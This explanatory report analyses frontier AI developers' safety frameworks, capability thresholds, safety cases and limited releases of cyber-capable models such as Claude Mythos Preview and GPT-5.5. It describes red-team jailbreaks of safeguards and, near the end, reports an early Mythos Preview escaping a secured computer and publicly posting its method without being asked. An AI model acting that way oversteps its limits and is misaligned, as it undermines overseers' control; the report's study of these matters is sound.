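Google DeepMind's capability thresholds, called critical capability levels, are levels at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company added no safeguards. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0*, which applied in the summer of 2025, the company ran "early warning evaluations" with an alert threshold. The alert is meant to go off before a model reaches the critical level, so that the company has time to respond. The alert does not block a release by itself.

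Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, which explores several lines of reasoning in parallel, set off the alert for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The critical level for these risks covers models that could significantly help someone with few resources cause mass casualties, compared with having no generative AI. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 1, 2025) attributes the alert mainly to the model's general capabilities and the judgement of 15 experts, eight from Google and seven from outside. The experts worked through attack scenarios and estimated that the model gave substantially more help than web searches with some stages of an attack. But it did not consistently get an attacker past all the difficult steps, and outside testers found mistakes that only an expert would notice.

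Google DeepMind could not tell whether Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the critical level, so it applied safeguards as a precaution. It identified the steps of an attack that an amateur would find hardest, and used training and filtering to keep the model from helping with them. It also limited how much each person could use the model. Automated checks reviewed past traffic, specialists examined what the checks flagged, and the company could close accounts. Red-teamers attacked the safeguards, using universal jailbreaks among other methods. Google DeepMind then wrote a safety case based on these measures, and its Responsibility and Safety Council reviewed it before launch.

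Deep Think's safeguards were in place at launch, unlike Grok 4's. Outside testing of the model's abilities was unfinished, but this mattered less because Google had already assumed that the model might be dangerous. A bigger gap is that the model card reports many scores for what Deep Think could do but gives no figures for how well its weapons safeguards resisted attack, how long it took to find a jailbreak, or how much residual risk the council accepted. Outsiders can therefore see that the council approved the case, but not what would have led it to refuse.

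### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the 2026 framework

Cybersecurity alerts had already become routine. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think both triggered one in 2025. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's document, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the alert threshold in 2026, but not the critical level, and that Google kept its mitigations active. An alert that most new models trigger gives little new warning, so the decision depends on the closer assessment that follows.

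Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) also lets the company move an alert threshold if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. That makes sense if the threshold was set too low, but the company could also use this rule to switch off an inconvenient alert. The framework adds a lower tier of "tracked" capability levels, which require an assessment of residual risk but not a full safety case.

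For a model that has crossed a misuse threshold, Google DeepMind decides whether safeguards have reduced the risk to "an acceptable level". It considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will deploy the model, how often people have attempted similar misuse, and what other public models offer. If a rival's model is equally capable and poorly protected, the company can conclude that its own release adds little risk. OpenAI used this marginal-risk argument for gpt-oss, and it has the same weakness when several developers use it in turn. Google DeepMind can also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what protects comparable models.

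*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the update an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### A safety case with numbers

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer et al., 2025) describes how a hypothetical developer could use numbers in a safety case without reducing the decision to a single test score. The developer has red-teamers attack the safeguards and records how much effort each bypass takes. It then estimates how many people would try to misuse the model, how many of them would put in that much effort, and how much harm they would cause. In this analysis, safeguards reduce risk partly by making misuse so slow that most people give up. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release and responds if the estimated risk exceeds a limit set beforehand.

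The earlier API example can illustrate these steps, again with invented numbers. It assumed that 2% of 200 yearly attempts would get past the safeguards, but here the developer has to justify the 2%. Suppose that red-teamers need an average of 60 hours to find a bypass, and that the developer closes each bypass after an attacker has got a third of the help they need. An attacker then needs three bypasses, which take 180 hours. If 2% of attackers would persist that long, the yearly harm is 0.004, as before, which is below the limit of 0.01.

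Now suppose someone publishes a technique that cuts the time per bypass to 10 hours. An attacker needs only 30 hours in total, and perhaps 15% would persist for that long. The yearly rate rises to 200 × 0.15 × 0.001 = 0.03, three times the limit, so the developer has to fix the flaw or restrict access. It can also calculate how quickly it must act. If *x* is the share of the year spent at the higher rate, the year's total stays within the limit as long as

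0.03*x* + 0.004(1 − *x*) ≤ 0.01.

So *x* can be at most about 0.23 years, or 84 days. A developer that wanted to stay below the limit at all times would have to respond immediately.

Developers can measure some of these inputs, as Anthropic did when it counted the hours its red-teamers needed to find a serious jailbreak. But nobody has good data on how many people want to build a biological weapon or how long they would keep trying. And professional red-teamers may find bypasses much faster than a novice would, or miss one that spreads online.

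Even so, writing the estimates down makes them easier to challenge. Google DeepMind similarly argued, but without numbers, that an attacker would need many interactions with Deep Think and that each one would increase the chance of detection. If the company had given numbers, a reviewer could see how many interactions it assumed and check whether the conclusion still held with half as many.

### How twelve frameworks scored

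Most companies' published policies fall far short of this kind of argument. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a paper by researchers at the AI risk management nonprofit SaferAI, scores 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. The researchers adapted the criteria from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under identifying risks, analyzing them, treating them and governing the process. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

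They wanted a company to state the most risk it would accept and to specify measurable signs of danger, each paired with a measurable level of protection. The company should also commit to pausing development or deployment if it could not reach that level. This is a conditional release rule based on an explicit risk limit.

Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best existing practices of all 12 would have scored 54%, so an impossibly demanding standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

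The researchers found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and that it was unclear who made the final decision or held a veto. Most of the policies METR compared do set conditions for halting deployment, so many companies seem to have a rule for stopping but keep much discretion over when to use it.

The scores measure written commitments, not their quality or whether companies keep them, so a company with a low score could still be careful in practice. The scoring also involves judgement, and one of the researchers helped write the risk-management standard behind the criteria. The criticism has lasted, though. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits five leading developers with fuller frameworks but concludes that these still have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds,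 independent audits or clear decision authority.

### Narrow tests and launch pressure

A developer can meet a numerical limit by training its model to refuse requests like those in the test, while the model still answers other kinds of harmful request. Reusing the same questions for each new model, as xAI did, makes this more likely even if nobody intends it. Google DeepMind partly avoids this in its ordinary content-safety tests, where independent evaluators keep the questions from the team that builds the model. A developer could do the same for weapons questions, replace them regularly, and have outsiders attack the finished product through every app and interface that will offer it.

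A council can consider evidence that a fixed test would miss, but it can also lower its standard to meet a launch date. There is no public evidence that this happened with Deep Think. However, Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro earlier that year before publishing its model card, though Google said it had done safety testing before the release. Outsiders would probably not find out if a council lowered its standard, because they never saw the original one.

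xAI's numbers did not withstand pressure either, since the company exceeded one within days and later dropped both. But anyone could detect the Grok Code Fast 1 breach by comparing two public documents. For a safety case to be as easy to check, a developer would have to publish its risk limit and main assumptions before it knew the test results, withholding only details that would help an attacker. It would also need a reviewer who does not answer to the team launching the product and who has the power to delay the launch.

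## What a crossed threshold requires under Anthropic's 2026 policy

xAI dropped its numerical limits in 2026, and Anthropic gave up a more important promise the same year. Until February, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had measures that kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, removed that wording. When a model crosses a threshold, Anthropic must now keep certain protections, work toward published goals and report on the risk. In most circumstances, it no longer has to stop if stronger protections are missing.

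### Before and after version 3.0

The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do.

| Threshold | Before February 2026 | Anthropic's own plan now | Recommendation for the whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic training obtain and use known types of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 safeguards, or no release | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
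| Helping expert teams develop new types | Stronger safeguards, mostly undefined, or a pause | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded groups, probably with security against theft by states |
| AI systems with sensitive access that could commit sabotage | No separate threshold | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage |
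| Automating AI research | A written case that Anthropic had dealt with the risks, then stronger safeguards or a pause at a higher level | Five security, monitoring, testing and reporting duties | A strong argument covering state-backed attackers, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

Anthropic has replaced the old promise with two kinds of document. Every three to six months, it must write a Risk Report that estimates the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally, and explains whether the benefits justify that risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", though it promises to grade its own progress publicly.

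Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic did not weaken any protection already in place. But the company dropped a requirement that was about to matter. Under the old policy, once a model could do the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to write a case that it had dealt with the risks of misaligned models. On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 removed both the threshold and the required case. Anthropic had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, so it had not avoided the subject, but the timing resembles that of the change to its security standard shortly before it released Opus 4.

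Anthropic then revised the policy four times by July. Version 3.1 confirmed that the company could still choose to pause. Version 3.2 let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's board, request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. Version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new weapons as the ability to replace scarce experts. Version 3.4, which Anthropic still listed as current on December 2, made the threshold for automated AI research harder to meet. Anthropic would not count that threshold as crossed if AI greatly sped up research but overall progress was steady or slowing. The company also now promises fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance.

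### Why Anthropic gave up the promise to pause

Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if one developer paused to add safeguards while others continued. The least careful developers would then set the pace of development, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. In February, Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

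Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else. He had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. Nine months after applying ASL-3 to Opus 4, and despite a well-funded randomized trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, but it could no longer show that the risk was low. Karnofsky expected that a company pausing under such uncertainty would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He thought a lone pause might be right in some future situation, but he couldn't define that situation well enough to commit to pausing.

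Every leading developer can make this argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them pauses. Karnofsky responds to this weakness by arguing that some companies close to the front would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, so Anthropic would gain little by promising to pause first.

His other argument is that the old policy made it harder to judge honestly whether a model had crossed a threshold. The higher thresholds seemed to require security against state-backed hackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross them within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such security in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the company's products so severely that the effect would be similar. So if Anthropic's staff declared a threshold crossed, their own employer would have had to stop or slow down. Test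 results were rarely clear, and staff could usually find a reasonable argument that a model was still below the threshold. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company isn't sure whether its model has crossed a threshold, and that denying the crossing carries a 30% chance of a scandal as harmful to the company as a 20-week delay. On average, denial is then as harmful as a six-week delay. The company does better by declaring the crossing if the threshold requires filters that take four weeks to finish, but much better by denying it if the threshold requires a two-year pause (about 104 weeks), even though the evidence about the model is the same in both cases.

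Anthropic's behavior fits this pattern, as far as anyone can tell. It accepted ASL-3 for Opus 4 while still unsure whether the model required it, and the burden was manageable. The evidence of pressure at the higher thresholds comes mainly from Karnofsky, who was defending a change he had pushed for. But his account doesn't flatter his employer, which makes it more believable.

### When the consequences are cheap

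A company that expects its safeguards to pass loses little by admitting that its model has crossed a threshold. The pressure then shifts to the judgement of the safeguards. Suppose the company in the example has declared the crossing and would need ten weeks to bring its safeguards up to standard. Calling the existing ones adequate would again lose it six weeks on average, so the company does that. In the earlier notation, a company is under pressure to find that *C* < *T* when *R* is very demanding, and that *S* ≥ *R* when *R* is vague or easy to meet.

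Something like this may have happened with ASL-3 security. According to Karnofsky, some people believed the standard required Anthropic to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, while others believed it didn't. He considered the stricter goal unrealistic in the time available. That probably helps explain why Anthropic excluded such insiders from the standard eight days before it released Opus 4.

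Risk Reports are meant to relieve both kinds of pressure, because their writers have to describe the risk but don't have to show that it meets a standard. At the higher thresholds, however, Anthropic achieved this by removing the condition. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, still decide whether the benefits justify the risk, and both have the same commercial reasons as before to conclude that the benefits do. Karnofsky concedes that nothing in the policy forces the reports to be good. He expects outsiders to compare companies' reports, and he thinks public embarrassment and poor performance reviews will still push staff to meet the roadmap's goals.

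### Competitor clauses

Anthropic's 2023 policy let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help prevent. The 2024 exception was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or would soon pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without "equivalent" protections. If Anthropic did so, it would also press the US government to regulate. Williams and Freund conclude that all of Anthropic's commitments were therefore conditional in principle, though many people read them as binding.

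OpenAI's clause, described earlier, lets the company relax its safeguards after a rival's release only if they stay stronger than the rival's and the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind's framework has a similar effect because it lets the company take rivals' models and security into account.

Two companies that are each required to stay ahead of the other can still drive each other's safeguards down if they measure them differently. Suppose companies A and B score their filters and account checks out of ten each. A counts account checks twice as much as filters, and B does the opposite. Each may lower its safeguards as long as its total stays above its rival's under its own weighting. B has just released a model with weaker account checks than A's.

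| Step | A's filters and checks | B's filters and checks | Totals by the measure of the company making the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 and 8 | 8 and 6 | None |
| A cuts its filters | 5 and 8 | 8 and 6 | A has 21, B has 20 |
| B cuts its checks | 5 and 8 | 8 and 3 | B has 19, A has 18 |
| A cuts both | 3 and 6 | 8 and 3 | A has 15, B has 14 |
| B cuts its filters | 3 and 6 | 5 and 3 | B has 13, A has 12 |

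Both companies have given up more than 40% of their points, and each stayed ahead by its own measure at every cut. OpenAI's condition about overall risk might block the first large cut but would be less effective against a series of small ones. With a shared measure, A could never have gone below B's starting level, and B could not have used the clause at all. A fixed minimum would also stop the decline.

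As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic's old policy started with strict safeguards and let the company relax them if rivals had weaker ones. Version 3.0 starts with less strict safeguards, and Anthropic will add the stronger measures only if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

The new policy requires a delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will have one imminently, and has clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, it must delay until it matches their protections. Both requirements depend on Anthropic having the evidence, and Karnofsky admits that it's very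 hard to know how well rivals protect their models. The policy does not require a delay when several companies are close together and nobody knows how careful the others are.

Anthropic made it harder to use rivals as an excuse. If it thinks AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and it relies partly on rivals' models to justify continuing, it must explain the comparison and describe what it did to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

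### Support and criticism

Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They disliked the rewrite at first but came to support it on balance. They saw three options for Anthropic. It could keep its promise to pause and follow through, which would mean falling behind. It could keep the promise and later use the competitor clause, which would tempt it to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. Or it could drop the promise openly and publish more about its risks, which they considered the best choice.

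They still thought the change made Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risk. Breaking an explicit promise would have drawn public scrutiny and perhaps regulators' attention, but they did not expect the same reaction to a Risk Report that admitted a high risk. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added transparency. They thought Anthropic could have promised minimum staffing for its safety goals, or board approval before it deployed models above a certain level, and that either would have been a relatively small burden.

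Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was much harsher in his replies to Karnofsky. He said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and he called the change a "meaningful breaking of a promise". He had warned them that security against state hackers was unachievable and that Anthropic would change the standard before it had to meet it. He wrote that "if-then commitments are dead" and that people concerned about AI should work for laws that slow development directly, such as liability for harm or limits on building data centers.

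Karnofsky agreed that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, but denied that a voluntary pause had ever been a main goal. He pointed out that in his 2024 paper on if-then commitments he had suggested an escape clause for cases where a less careful developer was close to building a more capable model. In the same paper he had also asked developers to delay deployment or development until their safeguards were ready, so both men could cite it in support of their positions. Karnofsky agreed that some of the original hopes now looked "untenable" because governments had shown so little interest in slowing AI, but he thought this counted even more strongly against campaigns for an immediate pause. He also thought that testing models and adding matching safeguards had significantly changed how companies behave.

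Habryka seems right about the promise, because outsiders could not have relied on a commitment that the company would drop when it became too burdensome. Karnofsky has the better evidence that the rules had some effect. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without the policy, which gave many teams a common goal. That success came at a threshold where the required safeguards were difficult but possible to build.

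### The November 2026 declaration

The most important test of the new rules so far has been the threshold for automated AI research. Under version 3.4, Anthropic meets this threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI is dramatically speeding up progress. To meet the second condition, Anthropic must "observe or expect" progress at twice the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest sustained rate it has seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation explains much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if a normal year's gains are equivalent to nine times as much computing power, a doubled year's gains are equivalent to 81 times as much (9 × 9).

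In its public Risk Report in August, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but it was less certain in the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but still considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. A separate METR assessment published the same day found that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026).

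Five days later, Anthropic declared the threshold met. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found the declaration in an amended prospectus for the company's stock market listing, but no separate announcement. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones. The day before the declaration, it had published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it did not consider to have met the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the threshold can depend on the company's expected pace as well as on a single model's ability.

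The declaration obliged Anthropic to do five things:

- fund and complete ambitious research projects aimed at unprecedented security against the best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development work, and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behavior by staff or AI systems, and training that conflicts with its published principles for Claude;
- systematically assess how Claude behaves, partly by examining the model's internal workings and by testing whether its own audits can be fooled;
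- become better at finding jailbreaks internally than all the participants in its established bug bounty programs combined;
- publish Risk Reports on the progress and findings of this work, with a review by at least one independent outside expert.

The policy sets no deadline for finishing this work and does not require Anthropic to stop training or releasing models in the meantime. None of the five duties required the training delay and release pause that Anthropic announced at the end of the month.

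Much of the work was also under way before the declaration. Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company completed its jailbreak-finding goal on October 6, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with its bug bounties on biological weapons. That goal covered only the chemical and biological weapons classifiers, while the duty at the threshold refers to deployment safeguards in general.

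Outside review may be the most important new duty, but the policy is unclear about what must be reviewed. A Risk Report must undergo a full outside review when it is heavily redacted and covers a highly capable model. Anthropic has declared that it met the threshold as a company but has not said that any existing model is highly capable, so it could argue that only its reports on the five duties need outside review for now.

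The same finding would have had much heavier consequences for Anthropic under the old policy. Williams and Freund note that the old policy's top threshold for AI research also meant compressing two years of progress into one, and Karnofsky believed that declaring it crossed would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down. The company might well have avoided declaring this, especially based on a forecast, so its willingness to declare a crossed threshold in November gives some support to Karnofsky's argument about incentives. But Anthropic also had other reasons to speak. METR had just published its findings, and investors can sue a company that leaves a known risk out of a prospectus.

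Outsiders can't check the forecast behind the decision. According to Zinner, the filing does not identify the future models or specify how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic explained that the information could help other developers move faster. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but it leaves readers with little more than the company's word about a threshold that is mainly supposed to give the public better information.

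## Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and access limited to selected users

Anthropic kept selling its models after declaring a threshold crossed in November 2026, but in April it had restricted access to a model when no threshold in its policy required this. On April 7, it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills, and gave access only to selected organizations. Anthropic explained in a footnote to the model's *System Card* (2026) that the decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Sixteen days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which it treated as High in cybersecurity. Customers in general could use the model, but OpenAI kept the riskiest abilities for users it had vetted.

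### What the tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives AISI's first result for GPT-5.5, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives later figures for both models.

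| AISI test | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level hacking tasks, average success | 73% | 66.7%, give or take 15.9 points |
| The Last Ones, first published result | 3 of 10 attempts | 1 of 10 |
| The Last Ones, later result | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Simulated industrial system | Unsolved at first, later 3 of 10 | Unsolved in the first tests |

The later Mythos Preview results come from a newer version of the model. AISI did not explain why GPT-5.5's figure rose. With only ten attempts each, two equally able models would show a gap as large as six against three by chance more than a third of the time. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks when it had five tries at each, the highest score AISI had recorded on that measure.

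AISI gave both models up to 100 million tokens per attempt on the simulated networks, and their performance was still improving at that limit. The networks had no active defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The results therefore suggest a danger to small, poorly protected companies whose networks an attacker has already entered, but they do not show whether either model could defeat a well-defended network.

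Mythos Preview seems to have had a clearer lead in building working attacks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its June models reports a test of both models on known flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web programs. Mythos Preview completed 69% of the measured steps toward a working attack, and GPT-5.5 completed 34%. Anthropic had an interest in the comparison, but a program rather than a person graded the results.

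The developers' own work supports the same conclusion. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model turned many of them into working attacks. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 a similar task on well-protected software. GPT-5.5 searched for days and found credible flaws but never produced a complete working attack, so OpenAI placed it below the company's Critical threshold.

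The Critical level covers models that can build such attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. Mythos Preview may have been close to that level, although outside testers found that it couldn't discover a new way out of a properly configured and updated sandbox.

### How OpenAI released GPT-5.5

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group found that GPT-5.5's safeguards met the company's standard for High models. The company kept the refusal training, two-stage monitor and account enforcement it had used for GPT-5.3-Codex. It also tightened the monitor so that users outside its trusted access program could not get help with large-scale searches for software flaws or with combining several flaws into one attack.

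AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. This was quicker and more complete than its jailbreak of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI then changed the safeguards several times, but AISI couldn't check the final ones because the version OpenAI sent it had a configuration error. OpenAI reported that the launch version blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from separate tests by outside red-teamers. That is useful evidence about those jailbreaks. Although its framework did not require it, OpenAI could also have corrected the error and let AISI repeat its attack before the launch.

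### Limited release as a third outcome

A limited release falls between a general launch and a blocked release. In the earlier notation, the developer narrows the deployment surface *d* to a chosen group of users, so a model can meet the release conditions for that group but fail them for the public. Restricting who gets access reduces the number of misuse attempts, while filters reduce the share that succeed.

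Suppose a developer gives an agentic product to 50 organizations with 100 users each and turns off the filters. Each year, one user in 5,000 misuses the product or loses an account to someone who does. That makes one attempt a year, and without filters it always gets through. With the earlier 0.004 chance of serious harm, the expected number of serious harms is 0.004 a year, below the limit of 0.01. With 200 such organizations, it rises to 0.016, which is above the limit unless monitoring stops at least three in eight attempts. These numbers are invented, but they show why a developer can't assume that an arrangement that works for 50 organizations will also work for 200.

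Anthropic's Project Glasswing began with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain important software. Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* reported that the company later invited about 150 more.

Anthropic chose who could use Claude Mythos Preview. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) describes an allow-list on Amazon's cloud service that gave priority to companies critical to the internet and to maintainers of open-source software. Partners could use the model only for cybersecurity, such as finding flaws in their own systems. Anthropic monitored them for misuse but did not use its classifiers to block their requests.

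OpenAI instead invited people and organizations to apply. By May, it had three levels of access, which it described in OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026):

- Everyone else got GPT-5.5 with the standard safeguards.
- Verified defenders got fewer refusals for work such as analyzing malicious software and checking that a repair works.
- A smaller group responsible for critical infrastructure got a preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version trained to refuse less, for authorized tests that imitate real attacks.

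The verified defenders' version still blocked password theft, the deployment of malicious software and attacks on other people's systems. The access levels differed mainly in what the model would agree to do, since OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. In one of OpenAI's examples, GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted a request to test an attack on a named live system, but the defenders' version declined it. Such a request doesn't establish whether the system's owner has given permission. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would require more confidence about who the users are, which systems they are targeting and whether their work is authorized.

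Limited release gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers have a similar tool. In this case they had little time, because sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI's customers could use a model that AISI later found to match the first tested version of Mythos Preview on The Last Ones. Customers had to get past the model's filters to use that capability, but AISI had done so in six hours.

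### When an admitted user is compromised

A developer can learn something about an organization by vetting it when it applies for access, but vetting does much less to protect against an employee who later sells access or an attacker who steals a login. OpenAI therefore required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on stronger account security from June 1, 2026, while organizations could instead confirm that their logins resist phishing. As with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI can also restrict or suspend an account whose activity looks dangerous.

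Someone who stole access to Mythos Preview would have faced monitoring, but classifiers would not have blocked their requests automatically. Anthropic could have cut off the account only after noticing the misuse, and by then the thief might already have had a working attack. A headline on the page *Anthropic Restricts Claude Mythos AI Access Through Project Glasswing for Security Research*, from the news aggregator Feedbagel, refers to unauthorized users reaching Mythos, but the headline alone doesn't establish what happened.

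Monitoring also depends on records. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page says that Mythos traffic is kept for 30 days by default. Some verified customers who already had agreements that Anthropic would keep no data can continue under those terms until a new monitoring system is ready. They may have good privacy reasons, but investigators would have less evidence if someone stole one of their accounts.

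An admitted user can also leak the model's findings. An attacker can use a list of unrepaired flaws without access to the model, so partners have to protect their results as carefully as their logins.

Vetting users also does not remove the risk that the model itself will take unauthorized actions. During testing, Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape a secured computer and notify a researcher. It did both, then posted details of its method on several obscure public websites without being asked. Anthropic saw the most serious incidents of this kind only in early versions.

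### From Mythos Preview to Fable

Anthropic said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally but wanted to offer customers models of similar ability once it had better safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company launched Claude Fable 5 nine weeks later, on June 9, alongside Claude Mythos 5 for existing Mythos users. The two products have the same weights, but Fable 5 has extra classifiers for subjects including cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic removed some of these safeguards from Mythos 5 for its vetted partners.

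The cyber safeguard follows the two-stage design that Cunningham and colleagues tested for weapons questions. When the safeguard blocks a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most interfaces. This lets Anthropic block a broad range of security requests while still giving customers an answer.

The safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs of the Chrome test, but they took an average of 27 turns to do so, and the stronger model was working until then. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 gave attackers no more help than Opus 4.8, and that its cyber safeguards were extremely difficult but not impossible to break.

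On June 12, Anthropic received a US export control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and it disabled both models for everyone, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, linked the order to concerns about the cybersecurity safeguards. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic objected that no model could yet resist every jailbreak and that the same standard "would essentially halt all new model deployments" if applied across the industry. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

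Anthropic kept the two-product arrangement. It released Fable 5.1 on September 1, and mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, noted that only US organizations could get Mythos 5.1 at the time. In October, Anthropic opened a three-tier verification program in which security teams apply for the level they need. This is closer to OpenAI's approach. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are again one model with different safeguards.

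On a test of long cyberattacks, Claude Opus 5.5, a model in Anthropic's ordinary product line, scored 67.6% without its safeguards, compared with 61.7% for the restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic therefore relies on classifiers to contain abilities that it had recently reserved for vetted users.

### A restriction that no rule required

Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview even though it had no cyber threshold, while OpenAI, which had one, released GPT-5.5 more broadly. So a developer can be cautious without a threshold, and OpenAI's threshold did not prevent it from launching with safeguards that AISI had been unable to verify. But Anthropic chose to be cautious in April, and it could have reversed that decision the next day without breaking its policy.

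Even if Anthropic judged Fable 5's safeguards correctly, nobody outside the company could check whether it had met its own condition for release. In April, it had stated a general aim of better detecting and blocking the most dangerous outputs, but gave no measure of how good the safeguards had to be. When the government objected, Anthropic also couldn't cite a cyber standard in its scaling policy, because it had dropped cyber operations from that policy on February 24, the same day it gave staff the first early version of Mythos Preview.

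Anthropic defines cyber tiers in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework. Tier 1 covers models that give meaningful help with known kinds of attack but still need people to carry out large operations. Tier 2 covers models that can run whole operations independently and develop new methods. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1 and described the additional safeguards on Fable 5, its most capable public model, as a choice based on the model's strong results. So the framework did not require the main protections on Fable 5 either.

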